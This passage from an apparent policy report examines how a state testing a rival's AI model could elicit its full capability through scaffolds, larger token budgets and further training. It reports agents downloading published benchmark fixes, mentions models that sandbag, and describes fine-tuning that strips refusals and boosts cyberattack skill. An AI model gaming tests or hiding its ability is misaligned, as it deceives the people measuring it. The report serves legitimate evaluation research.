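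Barnett and Thiergart suggest that better models will depend less on specialized scaffolds, as Starace had also predicted. In this experiment, that was true of Anthropic's models on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for the weakest model, 13 for the middle one and 3 for the strongest. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28. Perhaps a strong model can manage with any scaffold as long as the task is well within its reach. A capability line would concern tasks at the limit of what the model can do, and these results give no sign that the dependence on scaffolds goes away there.

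A scaffold that lowers costs also does not necessarily let a model do anything new. Without the hundredfold saving on the MIT team's list, a rich state could still get the same answers from the worse scaffold by paying more. Liu and Han likewise found that scaffolds differed more in cost than in accuracy. For one model, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in solved tasks. *GVS5H* (2026) describes a scaffold that roughly triples the cost of running any given model but lets one of OpenAI's cheaper GPT-5.6 models match the accuracy of a more expensive one at under half the price. Such savings affect what a model can do only if the computing budget would otherwise run out.

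Finally, a scaffold can be too well adapted to a test. Designers who have studied a benchmark for months may build in tricks that work nowhere else, as Gundlach and colleagues warn about the specialized scaffolds in their data. Tools can inflate a score more directly. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents had web access, and in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models they downloaded the published repair. Liu and Han discarded those runs and removed the web access. A state that accused its rival on the basis of such a score would lose the argument once the rival saw the records.

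### When a scaffold fits one model

Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one of the leaderboard's benchmarks, CORE-Bench, in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. Gundlach and colleagues suggest this may be because Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust Claude Code to suit Claude, so the two improve together in a way outsiders can't easily copy. They add that they can't tell from their data whether this has happened.

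Other evidence is mixed. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points in another, while models without that training varied far less. Training can therefore fit a model closely to one scaffold. But Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code than in ReAct on METR's tasks, and Opus 5.5 did about as well in mini-SWE-agent as in Claude Code. Anthropic's models seem able to write software without the company's own scaffold, whatever training they have had in it.

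The MIT team concludes that if a model and its scaffold depend closely on each other, a thief needs both to get the full performance, so stealing either one alone does less damage. Developers could strengthen this dependence by making the scaffold rely on tools that exist only inside the company. But if a scaffold works well with any model, leaking it could improve many models at once.

A close fit between a model and its scaffold would help protect the developer from thieves, but it would also make a stolen copy worse evidence of what the model can do. Suppose the rival's model manages 45-hour tasks in the scaffold it was trained with and 25-hour tasks in any other. A state that had stolen only the weights would measure 25 hours and wrongly conclude that the rival was staying below the 40-hour line. Even inspectors entitled to see the rival's scaffold would have to trust that the rival had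 given them its best one.

Scaffolds can leak too. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code with a file that let anyone recover the tool's source code. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the leak covered around 500,000 lines of code but not the weights of any Claude model. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the code included the agent's architecture, its connections to tools and the logic it uses to carry out tasks. Anthropic called the release a human error and withdrew it, but *Inside Claude Code* reports that people had already made more than 40,000 copies.

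Anyone who downloaded the code had the scaffold but not the model. A state that later stole the weights of a Claude model could run them in the software that Anthropic's customers were using in March 2026, but it would still lack any scaffold that Anthropic keeps for its own staff. A commercial scaffold is hard to keep secret because the company has to send some version of it to customers, whereas an internal one never has to be released.

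The leaked code may not have helped a tester much anyway. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lists the scores of Opus 4.6 in ten scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of 89 difficult tasks that an agent carries out through a command line. The lowest score was 58.0%, in Claude Code, and the highest was 81.8%.

### AI agents that write scaffolds

An AI agent built one of the ten scaffolds on that list. Until recently, people built scaffolds by hand. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey, notes that manual tuning often stalls or breaks something that used to work. Liu and Han cite a study of one scaffold in which 35 consecutive releases brought no significant gain on a fixed model and nearly doubled token use.

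Lee and colleagues used Claude Code, running on Opus 4.6, to write scaffolds. The agent has a folder with the code and scores of every scaffold tried so far, and a full record of what the model did on each task. It reads through these, works out why attempts failed and writes a new scaffold. The system then tests the new scaffold, adds the results to the folder and starts again. A typical search tries about 60 scaffolds in a few hours. The weights of the model under test never change. Lee and colleagues think this kind of search became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents had improved enough.

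The detailed records made a large difference. In an experiment on sorting texts into categories, the typical scaffold scored 50.0% when the agent could read the full records and 34.6% when the agent saw only the earlier code and scores.

On Terminal-Bench 2, Opus 4.6 scored 76.4% with the agent's scaffold and 74.7% with the better of the two hand-built scaffolds from which the search began. The 81.8% came from ForgeCode, a commercial scaffold, and Lee and colleagues could not reproduce it from the published code. The smaller Haiku 4.5 scored 37.6% with their scaffold and 27.5% with Claude Code. They searched and tested on the same 89 tasks, so part of the gain may not carry over to other tasks. A separate experiment on 200 olympiad-level mathematics problems avoided this overlap. In that experiment, one scaffold raised the average score of five models from 34.1% to 38.8%, and four of the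 five had played no part in the search.

In *HarnessFlow* (November 2026), Hong, Wang and colleagues ran a stricter test with GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. They split each of six benchmarks in two and judged the agent's final scaffold on tasks it had never seen. The agent had 15 attempts per benchmark. Their method keeps a tree of all the scaffolds so far and usually develops the best ones, but sometimes returns to a promising one that it has explored less.

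| Benchmark | Starting scaffold | Codex | Agent's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAU2-bench (customer service) | 64.0% | 75.9% | 81.8% |
| AppWorld (everyday apps) | 72.0% | 73.2% | 80.8% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.8% | 66.2% | 69.5% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research questions) | 72.4% | 74.7% | 76.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 67.1% | 68.7% | 75.4% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (writing programs) | 28.3% | 30.2% | 32.5% |
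| Average | 58.6% | 64.8% | 69.5% |

The agent's scaffolds also cost less than half as much to run as Codex. The gains over the starting scaffold range from about 4 points to almost 22, which is another reason to expect studies on different tasks to disagree. Even on software repair, where Liu and Han found little difference between finished products, the search added 8 points. Liu and Han compared scaffolds that people had designed for general use, while the agent could design one for this model and this kind of task.

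A state with a copy of its rival's weights no longer needs to steal the rival's scaffold or hire a large team to build its own for a good test, because an agent can try dozens of designs in the time an engineer would need for one. The state can also see how quickly the improvements level off. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, the best score on the practice tasks averaged 71.5% after three attempts and 74.2% after fifteen, so the last twelve attempts added less than three points.

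When a search stops improving, that is weak evidence that it has found the model's best performance. Hong and colleagues also ran the earlier method, Meta-Harness, with the same model and the same number of attempts (15). It averaged 65.5% on the final tasks, four points below their own method. A tester who used the best published method in March 2026 would have missed those four points, and a better method appeared within eight months. Lee and colleagues expect their kind of search to improve automatically as coding agents improve.

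These searches also need many short tasks with automatic scoring. Hong and colleagues ran every scaffold five times on about 100 practice tasks, for a total of roughly 7,500 attempts per benchmark. A test near a 40-hour threshold would have fewer and much longer tasks. The same search would be far more expensive, and with so few tasks, the agent would be more likely to find a scaffold that works well only on them.

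Some systems in the survey have the agent use its own model to diagnose its failures and rewrite its scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues think future models might build whatever tools they need, but that scaffolds will more likely stay important. If models do become good at building scaffolds, that skill will be in the weights, and a state with a copy could test for it by giving the model a plain command line and enough time to build one.

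## Experiments that give the same model more computation

A tester can also give the model more computation without changing its weights or scaffold. The tester can use this test-time compute serially, in one long attempt that gives the model room to explore, make mistakes and fix them. The tester can also use the same amount in parallel, by running several shorter attempts that each start from scratch and counting the task as solved if any of them succeeds. For example, a budget of 50 million tokens allows one attempt of 50 million tokens or ten of 5 million.

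A long attempt soon produces more text than the model can read at once. Some of the models below can read only 200,000 tokens at a time, so the scaffold had them summarize the older text and continue from the summary.

### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

The longer a task takes a person, the more tokens an agent needs for it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked this on 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks, using the successful run by any model that used the fewest tokens on each task. AISI's July 2026 blog post *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens grows as human time to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. Individual tasks vary a lot around this trend, and AISI has looked for it only in software and cybersecurity.

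If a one-hour task needs 2 million tokens, a ten-hour task would need 10 to 20 million. With a cap of 5 million, the model would have a fair chance at the one-hour tasks and almost none at the ten-hour ones, so its scores would look just like those of a model that can't do long tasks. Testers calculate a time horizon from this pattern of scores, so a low cap alone can produce a short horizon.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates the extra computation that larger tasks need from extra computation spent on a task of the same size. The difference matters for a limit stated in hours. A fair test gives a model enough tokens to finish a 40-hour task, but a thousand tries at that task is an extraordinary effort, and the parties could reasonably disagree about whether a success on the 900th try should count.

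### Seven benchmarks at large budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by AISI researchers, reports the fullest experiments. They covered seven benchmarks and 12 models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between April 2025 and April 2026. The team ran six of the models on the five benchmarks in the table below. For the other two benchmarks, both sets of cyberattack tasks, it reused earlier AISI data, which covered ten models on one and five on the other. Every model ran in a plain ReAct loop, with each attempt capped at between 5 and 100 million tokens, depending on the benchmark.

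Models made five attempts at each task in each of two conditions. In both, a model could submit an answer, think again and submit another, up to 999 times. In one condition, the software only confirmed that it had saved the answer. In the other, which researchers call oracle feedback, it showed whether the answer was right and ended the attempt once it was. The cyberattack tasks used only oracle feedback.

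The team then compared scores at its own caps with scores at the budgets that published tests usually allow. Where those budgets vary, the table uses the highest. The last column gives the average gain for each tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap in the study | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
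| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that the two software benchmarks have little room for improvement beyond the usual budgets, which seems right for SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench 2, though, the gain is small mainly because the budget rose by only 37%. Its gain per tenfold increase in budget is closer to FrontierMath's than to SWE-Bench Pro's.

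The FrontierMath figure is the least reliable of the five. It is based on only 12 problems, so each one counts for about eight points, and the stated margin is ±11 points. The problems are also public, and the newer models may have been trained on them.

AISI reported in its July blog post that larger budgets raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. This appears to conflict with the table because the two start from different budgets, 1 million tokens in the blog post and 7.3 and 16 million in the table. Most of the improvement on these benchmarks evidently comes below the table's starting budgets. A budget of 1 million tokens isn't unusually small. Terminal-Bench 2 limits the time for each task, and McFadyen and colleagues estimate that the usual limits correspond to between 932,000 and 7.3 million tokens.

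A state that relies on others' published scores often can't tell where in this range they fall. The team reviewed 61 sources that reported results on these benchmarks, including papers, leaderboards and developers' announcements, and found that 69% gave no token budget.

Newer models tended to reach higher scores at the largest budgets on every benchmark the team compared except HealthBench. Most of the improvement came from solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently, and less came from needing fewer tokens. A token limit that was high enough for last year's model can therefore be too low for this year's. However, AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

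### Time horizons on cyberattack tasks

Extra computation has some of its largest effects on AISI's cyberattack tasks. In a typical task, the model must find a weakness in a small computer system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Until late 2025, extra tokens seldom helped, because models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from a mistake. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI and the security company Irregular published in March 2026, found that this had changed. When AISI raised the token limit from 10 million to 50 million, models solved about 8% of the tasks for the first time.

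Success rates rose by roughly the same number of points each time the token budget doubled. Going from 25 to 50 million tokens adds about as much as going from 1 to 2 million, at 25 times the price. But the average run with a cap of 50 million tokens cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. A government that suspects its rival of cheating on a treaty can afford many such runs.

AISI normally calculates time horizons with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, says this understates what the models can do. The low cap keeps old and new models comparable, and without it the best models solved so many tasks that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon.

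The July blog post estimated horizons at several token budgets. It took long runs and counted only successes that came within each budget, so the weights and the scaffold were the same throughout. At the frontier, the horizon at an 80% success rate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

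The horizons grew six- and sevenfold when the token budget grew twentyfold. If tokens were the only limit, AISI's relation between tokens and task length implies that the horizons should have grown at least twentyfold. The models' ability was probably a limit as well.

The token budget also affects how fast frontier models seem to improve. For models released in the year before the blog post, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. Growth 60% faster would mean a doubling every 2.9 months. A state that tests each new rival model at the same small budget would underestimate both how capable the models are and how quickly they are improving.

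The 14-hour estimate is uncertain. In May the longest task in AISI's collection took an expert 12 hours, so unless AISI had added longer ones by July, the estimate exceeds the length of every task it tested. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and most of the human times in the collection are experts' estimates rather than measurements. Also in May, Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks on every attempt with just 2.5 million tokens, which seems inconsistent with a frontier horizon of 2 hours at that budget. Both results can be correct, because AISI fits the horizon to the whole collection and a model can fail on shorter tasks. AISI's estimates are better evidence that the horizon grows several-fold with a larger token budget than that it reaches any particular number of hours.

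### The Last Ones

Short tasks test one skill at a time, so AISI built The Last Ones to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. It is a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to one part of the network and has to steal data from a protected database. Along the way, it must map the network, steal passwords, move between machines and figure out how unfamiliar programs work. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

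No model finished the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million, which is more than most benchmarks allow, would have recorded no successes. If the number of tokens needed grows with task length as AISI found elsewhere, a similar attack that takes an expert 40 hours would need at least 50 to 60 million.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports the first complete success. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts with a cap of 100 million tokens and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, AISI reported 6 successes in 10 attempts for a later version of Mythos Preview and 3 in 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

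A run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The simulation is easier than a real attack on a well-run company, since nobody defends the network and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. These differences limit what the result implies about real attacks, but they don't affect the comparison between budgets.

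By summer 2026 the best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, could nearly complete this test, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI has since built harder networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) covers one with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards against cyberattacks switched off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved this network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

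That is a jump from never to always between models released within months of each other, which supports the objection that the base model remains the main constraint. Models got further through The Last Ones with a larger compute budget, but some tasks seem to need better weights.

### Curves that keep rising and curves that go flat

A score at a single budget is one point on a curve of score against budget, and AISI wants testers to publish the whole curve. METR (2026) likewise treats ability as a score plotted against the tokens, time or money used. If the curve is still rising at the budget limit, the last score is not the most the model can do.

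McFadyen and colleagues checked the end of each curve by comparing the score at the cap with the score at half the cap. They called a curve flat if the score was rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens.

- On the short cyberattack tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. So were all six models on Terminal-Bench 2 at 10 million.
- On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million.
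- On FrontierMath, the two oldest models flattened early, while the newer ones mostly kept improving.
- On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of six models flattened somewhere between 64,000 and 5 million tokens.
- On HealthBench, all six models were flat before 16,000 tokens.

Gains on SWE-Bench Pro were small and showed no clear pattern. This fits METR's earlier finding that quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its time horizon. AISI suspects that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an attack. That can't fully explain the results, because an agent repairing software can also run its code.

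The two flat curves on The Last Ones have opposite causes. Anthropic's older Sonnet 4.5 got stuck early, while the later version of Mythos Preview had little left to gain because it had already completed most of the steps. When a curve flattens near the top of a benchmark, the tester needs a harder benchmark.

A flat curve at a lower score shows that a shortage of tokens isn't what makes the model fail in this set-up, and that using ten times as many on the same kind of attempt would be a waste, but it doesn't show that the model has reached the limit of its ability.

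To save money, the software stopped an attempt if the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. Without feedback, between 92% and 100% of the attempts on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended this way. Most of them never got near the cap, so a higher cap would not have changed their results. The models had stopped producing new answers under these particular instructions, and a scaffold that pushed them toward a different approach might have improved their performance.

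Splitting the budget can also reveal gains that a single long attempt misses. When the team divided each benchmark's full budget among ten separate attempts, the share of questions with at least one correct answer on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. On HealthBench, the share with at least one answer above a set score rose from 50% to 78%, even though a larger budget for a single attempt had not improved results. Some of the HealthBench gain may be luck, because an AI model grades the answers, often with large errors, and choosing the best of ten noisy grades favors answers that the grader overrated. The team argues that these errors cancel out because they go both ways, but they cancel out only in an average, not in the maximum used here. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is more solid because the team found hardly any wrong answers graded as correct.

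On the other three benchmarks, splitting the budget added only three to six points, and it began to help only near the cap. The newest models gained least. On FrontierMath, three of them did slightly worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) suggests that at large token budgets, a tester gains more by starting new attempts than by prolonging an old one. It rates each agent at different budgets on the Elo scale, which chess players use to compare strength. If one batch has ten times as many independent attempts as another, the odds are ten to one that it contains the best result, which equals a 400-point lead on the Elo scale. Starting afresh therefore always gains 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens. Several agents beat this rate at small budgets by building on their own work, but all of them fell below it at the largest.

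MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that the curves eventually level off for the models of every release period it examines. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American organization that works on the risks of advanced AI.) That helps a tester, who doesn't have to keep adding computation forever to find a model's best score. But the amount of computation at which the plateau begins has grown over time, so the tester has to find it again for each new model. MIRI also estimates that a developer who uses a tenth of the training computation needs about 25 times as much computation when the model runs to get the same performance.

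### When the tester gives away the answer

Oracle feedback, which shows whether each answer is right, can make a model look more useful than it would be in practice. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit further answers added 25 points with this feedback and only 9 without it. Someone who needed the answer couldn't provide this feedback, because they would have to know the answer already.

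The objection is weaker when the task itself shows whether an attempt succeeded. A programmer can run tests, and an attacker who has the stolen data knows that the attack worked. McFadyen and colleagues consider oracle feedback most realistic where an outside check already exists, and less so for open-ended expert reasoning. On Terminal-Bench 2 and FrontierMath, the feedback did not significantly change whether a model eventually succeeded. On SWE-Bench Pro, the difference was statistically significant but small. Further answers added 16 points with feedback and 13 without.

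The scores without feedback are also slightly inflated, because they count a task as solved if any of the model's answers was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Counting only the first or the last answer lowered scores on most benchmarks. Scores fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro.

The fair rule for a treaty depends on what the rival could check for itself. A state worried about cyberattacks can mostly rely on the results with feedback. For a task such as designing a laboratory experiment, where the outcome may take weeks to arrive, the results without feedback are a better guide, and the treaty should probably count only the model's final answer.

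### Estimating a large budget from a small one

Full tests at large budgets are affordable for now. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, describes a test with 107 tasks, five runs per task and 50 million tokens per run. At AISI's average of $10 per run, that test would cost a little over $5,000. Longer tasks will cost more. AISI mentions a test by the research group Epoch AI in which a model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild software, a task that would have taken an engineer weeks. Such runs may also take longer than an inspection's fixed timetable allows.

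It would help to predict the results of long runs from short ones, but this is harder than the smooth curves make it look, because those curves are averages. *EdgeBench* (2026) reports that curves for single tasks are often jagged and form a smooth S-shape only when researchers average over many tasks. The steady gain per doubling that AISI found may be the middle of such an S, and it is hard to tell from a straight stretch where the curve will bend.

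Jorgensen and colleagues therefore model each task separately. A model tends to need a similar number of tokens each time it solves a particular task, so its chance of success stays low until the budget approaches that number and then climbs quickly. With this approach, 20 runs that stopped at 1 million tokens were enough to tell one generation of models from the next. The long runs were still needed, because new models also solve tasks that no earlier model could, and the researchers found these hard to predict.

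## Experiments that train the same weights further

A state that uses a rival's model over the internet can change the prompt, the scaffold and the token budget, but it usually can't change the weights much. A state with its own copy can train the model as much as it likes. The rival can do the same, so a test without further training may miss much of what the model could become able to do. In some experiments, a few weeks of further training changed a model's scores more than most scaffolds do, while in others a skilled team with a large budget gained almost nothing.

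### How further training works

Supervised fine-tuning uses examples of a task paired with good solutions. Software runs each example through the model and adjusts the weights slightly so that the model gives each token of the solution a higher probability. Because the model learns by imitation, a person or another model must already be able to do the task.

Reinforcement learning needs only tasks and a way to score attempts. For example, the model might try to fix the same bug eight times. If two of the repairs pass the tests, the software adjusts the weights to make those two attempts more likely and the other six less likely. It repeats this with other bugs for hundreds or thousands of steps. If all eight attempts fail, they get the same score, so in the common versions of the method the model learns nothing from that bug.

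Further training can raise a model's test score for several reasons, and the higher score doesn't by itself show which one applies. Sometimes the trainer only wants to remove refusals. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and a model that declines every question on a test scores zero whatever its abilities. Training may also make a model consistently use a skill it already has. The model might solve a certain kind of problem once in fifty attempts because it usually answers too soon, and training can get it to check its work every time. If the model lacks the skill completely, training has to teach it. Fine-tuning may also expose a model that sandbags, or deliberately performs below its ability.

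### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss model in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe training the larger version, which has about 120 billion weights, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

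The researchers simulated an adversary that could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch but had technical expertise, good tools for reinforcement learning, relevant data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They used OpenAI's own best training methods, which made the simulated adversary close to the kind of bounding adversary that Redwood Research recommends.

First, a short run of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying removed almost all of its refusals of unsafe requests. The model still answered difficult science questions about as well as before.

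For biology, the researchers trained the model on relevant tasks with access to a web browser. Its scores rose substantially on many benchmarks, but mostly because it no longer refused and could use the browser. The released version had scored zero on one set of long written questions because it refused to answer, while the trained version beat the experts' baseline of about 20%. The trained version still scored below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

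The researchers compared the trained gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High level, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology benchmarks and did worse on the other three. On four outside benchmarks from SecureBio, a nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average.

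In cybersecurity, the training hardly helped. The researchers trained the model on 264 find-the-flag challenges, the same type as AISI's short cyberattack tasks. Its score on a separate set of professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. The researchers also tried fine-tuning on another model's successful attempts and having the model choose the best of several possible next steps, but nothing they tried added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

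Most of the failures Wallace and colleagues saw had little to do with cybersecurity. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained it extensively to work as an agent, so they weren't surprised that more practice on break-ins did little to fix these failures.

OpenAI's safety group concluded that the trained model did not reach High in either area, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI had an interest in this result because it was deciding whether to release its own model. But it also had better training tools than almost anyone who would later download the weights, so the result is some of the best evidence that a model's ordinary scores can be close to its maximum.

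The bound applies only to the methods and budget OpenAI used. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and incomplete, that their scaffolds were simple, and that a longer first phase of training might have added knowledge that reinforcement learning can't. They also left out the third danger OpenAI tracks, a model's ability to improve AI systems, because they thought a little more training was unlikely to increase that ability much. A capability line stated in hours of software work would be closer to this third danger than to the two they tested.

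The researchers also compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The trained gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the four in biology. But the researchers did not give the Chinese models the same training or tools, and they say their results therefore underestimate the worst these models could do. This error favored caution in the release decision, because it made gpt-oss look more advanced relative to what people could already download. The same error would be dangerous for a state assessing a rival's model. An American agency that compared a fully trained American model with a Chinese model that had no further training would overestimate its country's lead.

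### Large gains from one set of weights

The best-known example of a large gain is DeepSeek's. In late December 2024 the company published V3, a finished assistant, along with V3-Base, the version before post-training. On January 20, 2025 it published R1, which it had made by training V3-Base with a great deal of reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the finished V3 scored 39.2% and R1 scored 79.8%. Tests of V3 on such problems in December would have badly understated what a model trained from the same base could do less than four weeks later.

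DeepSeek also trained R1-Zero from V3-Base using only reinforcement learning, without first having it imitate worked examples. Its score on the same problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek later reported that R1's extra training cost $294,000, about a twentieth of the $5.6 million it had reported for training V3.

In a much smaller effort, *s1* (2025), a Stanford-led team including Muennighoff and Yang fine-tuned an open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion weights on just 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The model's AIME score rose from 27% (8 problems solved) to 50%, and to 57% (17 problems) when the software made it keep reasoning whenever it was about to stop early. The draft treaty on superintelligence would allow post-training runs thousands of times larger.

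Further training isn't always the best use of a small budget. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, gave a Qwen model 54 practice challenges from a high-school hacking competition and fine-tuned it on its own 33 successful attempts. It then did better on 36 new challenges, with no help from a stronger model or a human expert. Training for twice as long made its attempts more alike, so it gained less from repeated tries.

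The team's main result is that an attacker could raise the success rate by more than 40% with 8 hours on an H100, for less than $36. That gain came from having the model rewrite its own prompt after each failure, which requires no retraining. Part of the gain also comes from trying again, because the higher success rate is over several attempts while the 58% baseline is for one.

### American products built on Chinese weights

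By 2026, companies were retraining each other's open weights on a much larger scale. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, released Composer 2 in March and presented the model as its own work. Within a day, a developer found a label in the software that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Willison (2026) reproduces Moonshot's confirmation that Cursor had used the model under a commercial agreement. The model-testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) had covered K2.5 on January 27, about seven weeks before Composer 2 came out.

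Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company first trained K2.5 on a large amount of code, much as developers pretrain a model. Cursor then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks, in the same scaffold that its customers use.

The score rose from 36.0% to 61.3% on CursorBench, which Cursor makes from its engineers' own work, and from 47.3% to 61.7% on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software repairs in several programming languages, the gain depends on which K2.5 score is the baseline. Composer 2 scored 73.7%, while K2.5 scored 65.1% in Cursor's scaffold and 73.0% in Moonshot's own tests. By Moonshot's figure, all of Cursor's training added less than one point.

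The CursorBench result probably overstates Composer 2's ability, because Cursor wrote the test and trained the model in the scaffold the test uses. But CursorBench's tasks are closer to the long tasks that a capability line would cover. Their instructions are short and vague, and a typical solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 on the two public software-repair benchmarks that Cursor examined.

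This was a far larger effort than OpenAI's or the Stanford team's. *指控蒸馏的这一周，美国公司在 Kimi 上炼丹*, a commentary on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, quotes a Cursor vice president as saying that only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model went into the base. Cursor therefore used about three times as much computation as Moonshot had. If K2.5 cost roughly as much to train as DeepSeek's V3, Cursor's further training was well beyond the budget of OpenAI's imagined adversary.

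Cursor built Composer 2.5, released on May 18, from the same K2.5 checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) it had used before. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that training used 25 times as many artificially generated tasks as the previous version. Cursor's own training now made up 85% of the total computation, according to *Model Drop* (2026). *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes that Composer 2.5 ranked third on an independent index of coding agents. Less than four months had passed since Artificial Analysis covered K2.5.

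A small company can also do this with far less training. The 钛媒体 commentary describes Cura 1T, a healthcare model that the American startup actAVA built on Kimi K2.6. The startup left the original trillion weights unchanged and trained a small add-on, which the commentary puts at tens of millions of weights. ActAVA submitted its paper less than three months after K2.6 came out. It says its model beats the leading closed American models on five of six groups of medical tests. This is the company's own comparison, and it doesn't show how much better Cura 1T is than K2.6.

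### When the developer goes back to its own model

Moonshot has also greatly improved a model of its own. It unveiled Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026 (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*), and announced K3.1 Pro in late October. On its Kimi blog, Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with substantially more computation spent on post-training, mainly reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Franzen (2026) lists both models' scores in Artificial Analysis's tests in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.

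| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 13% | 67% |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA (software security) | 58% | 95% |
| Cyber Index (cybersecurity overall) | 41% | 64% |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 58% | 73% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 47% | 52% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 59% | 61% |
| CritPt (physics) | 23% | 25% |

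The gains are large where the model has to act over many steps and small where it mainly has to know or work out an answer. Even among programming tasks, they vary widely. On Moonshot's own benchmark of long coding tasks, the score rose only from 56% to 61%. Perhaps a specific weakness, such as poor handling of time limits, made K3 fail most of Terminal-Bench 4.0, and fixing it raised that score far more than it raised the model's general ability.

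K3.1 Pro may not be exactly K3 with more training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum, points out that Moonshot also changed an intermediate stage of training, so the two models probably share only the first and largest phase. A state that had tested K3 in the summer would still have faced a rival that had built a much better model by the autumn without repeating that phase.

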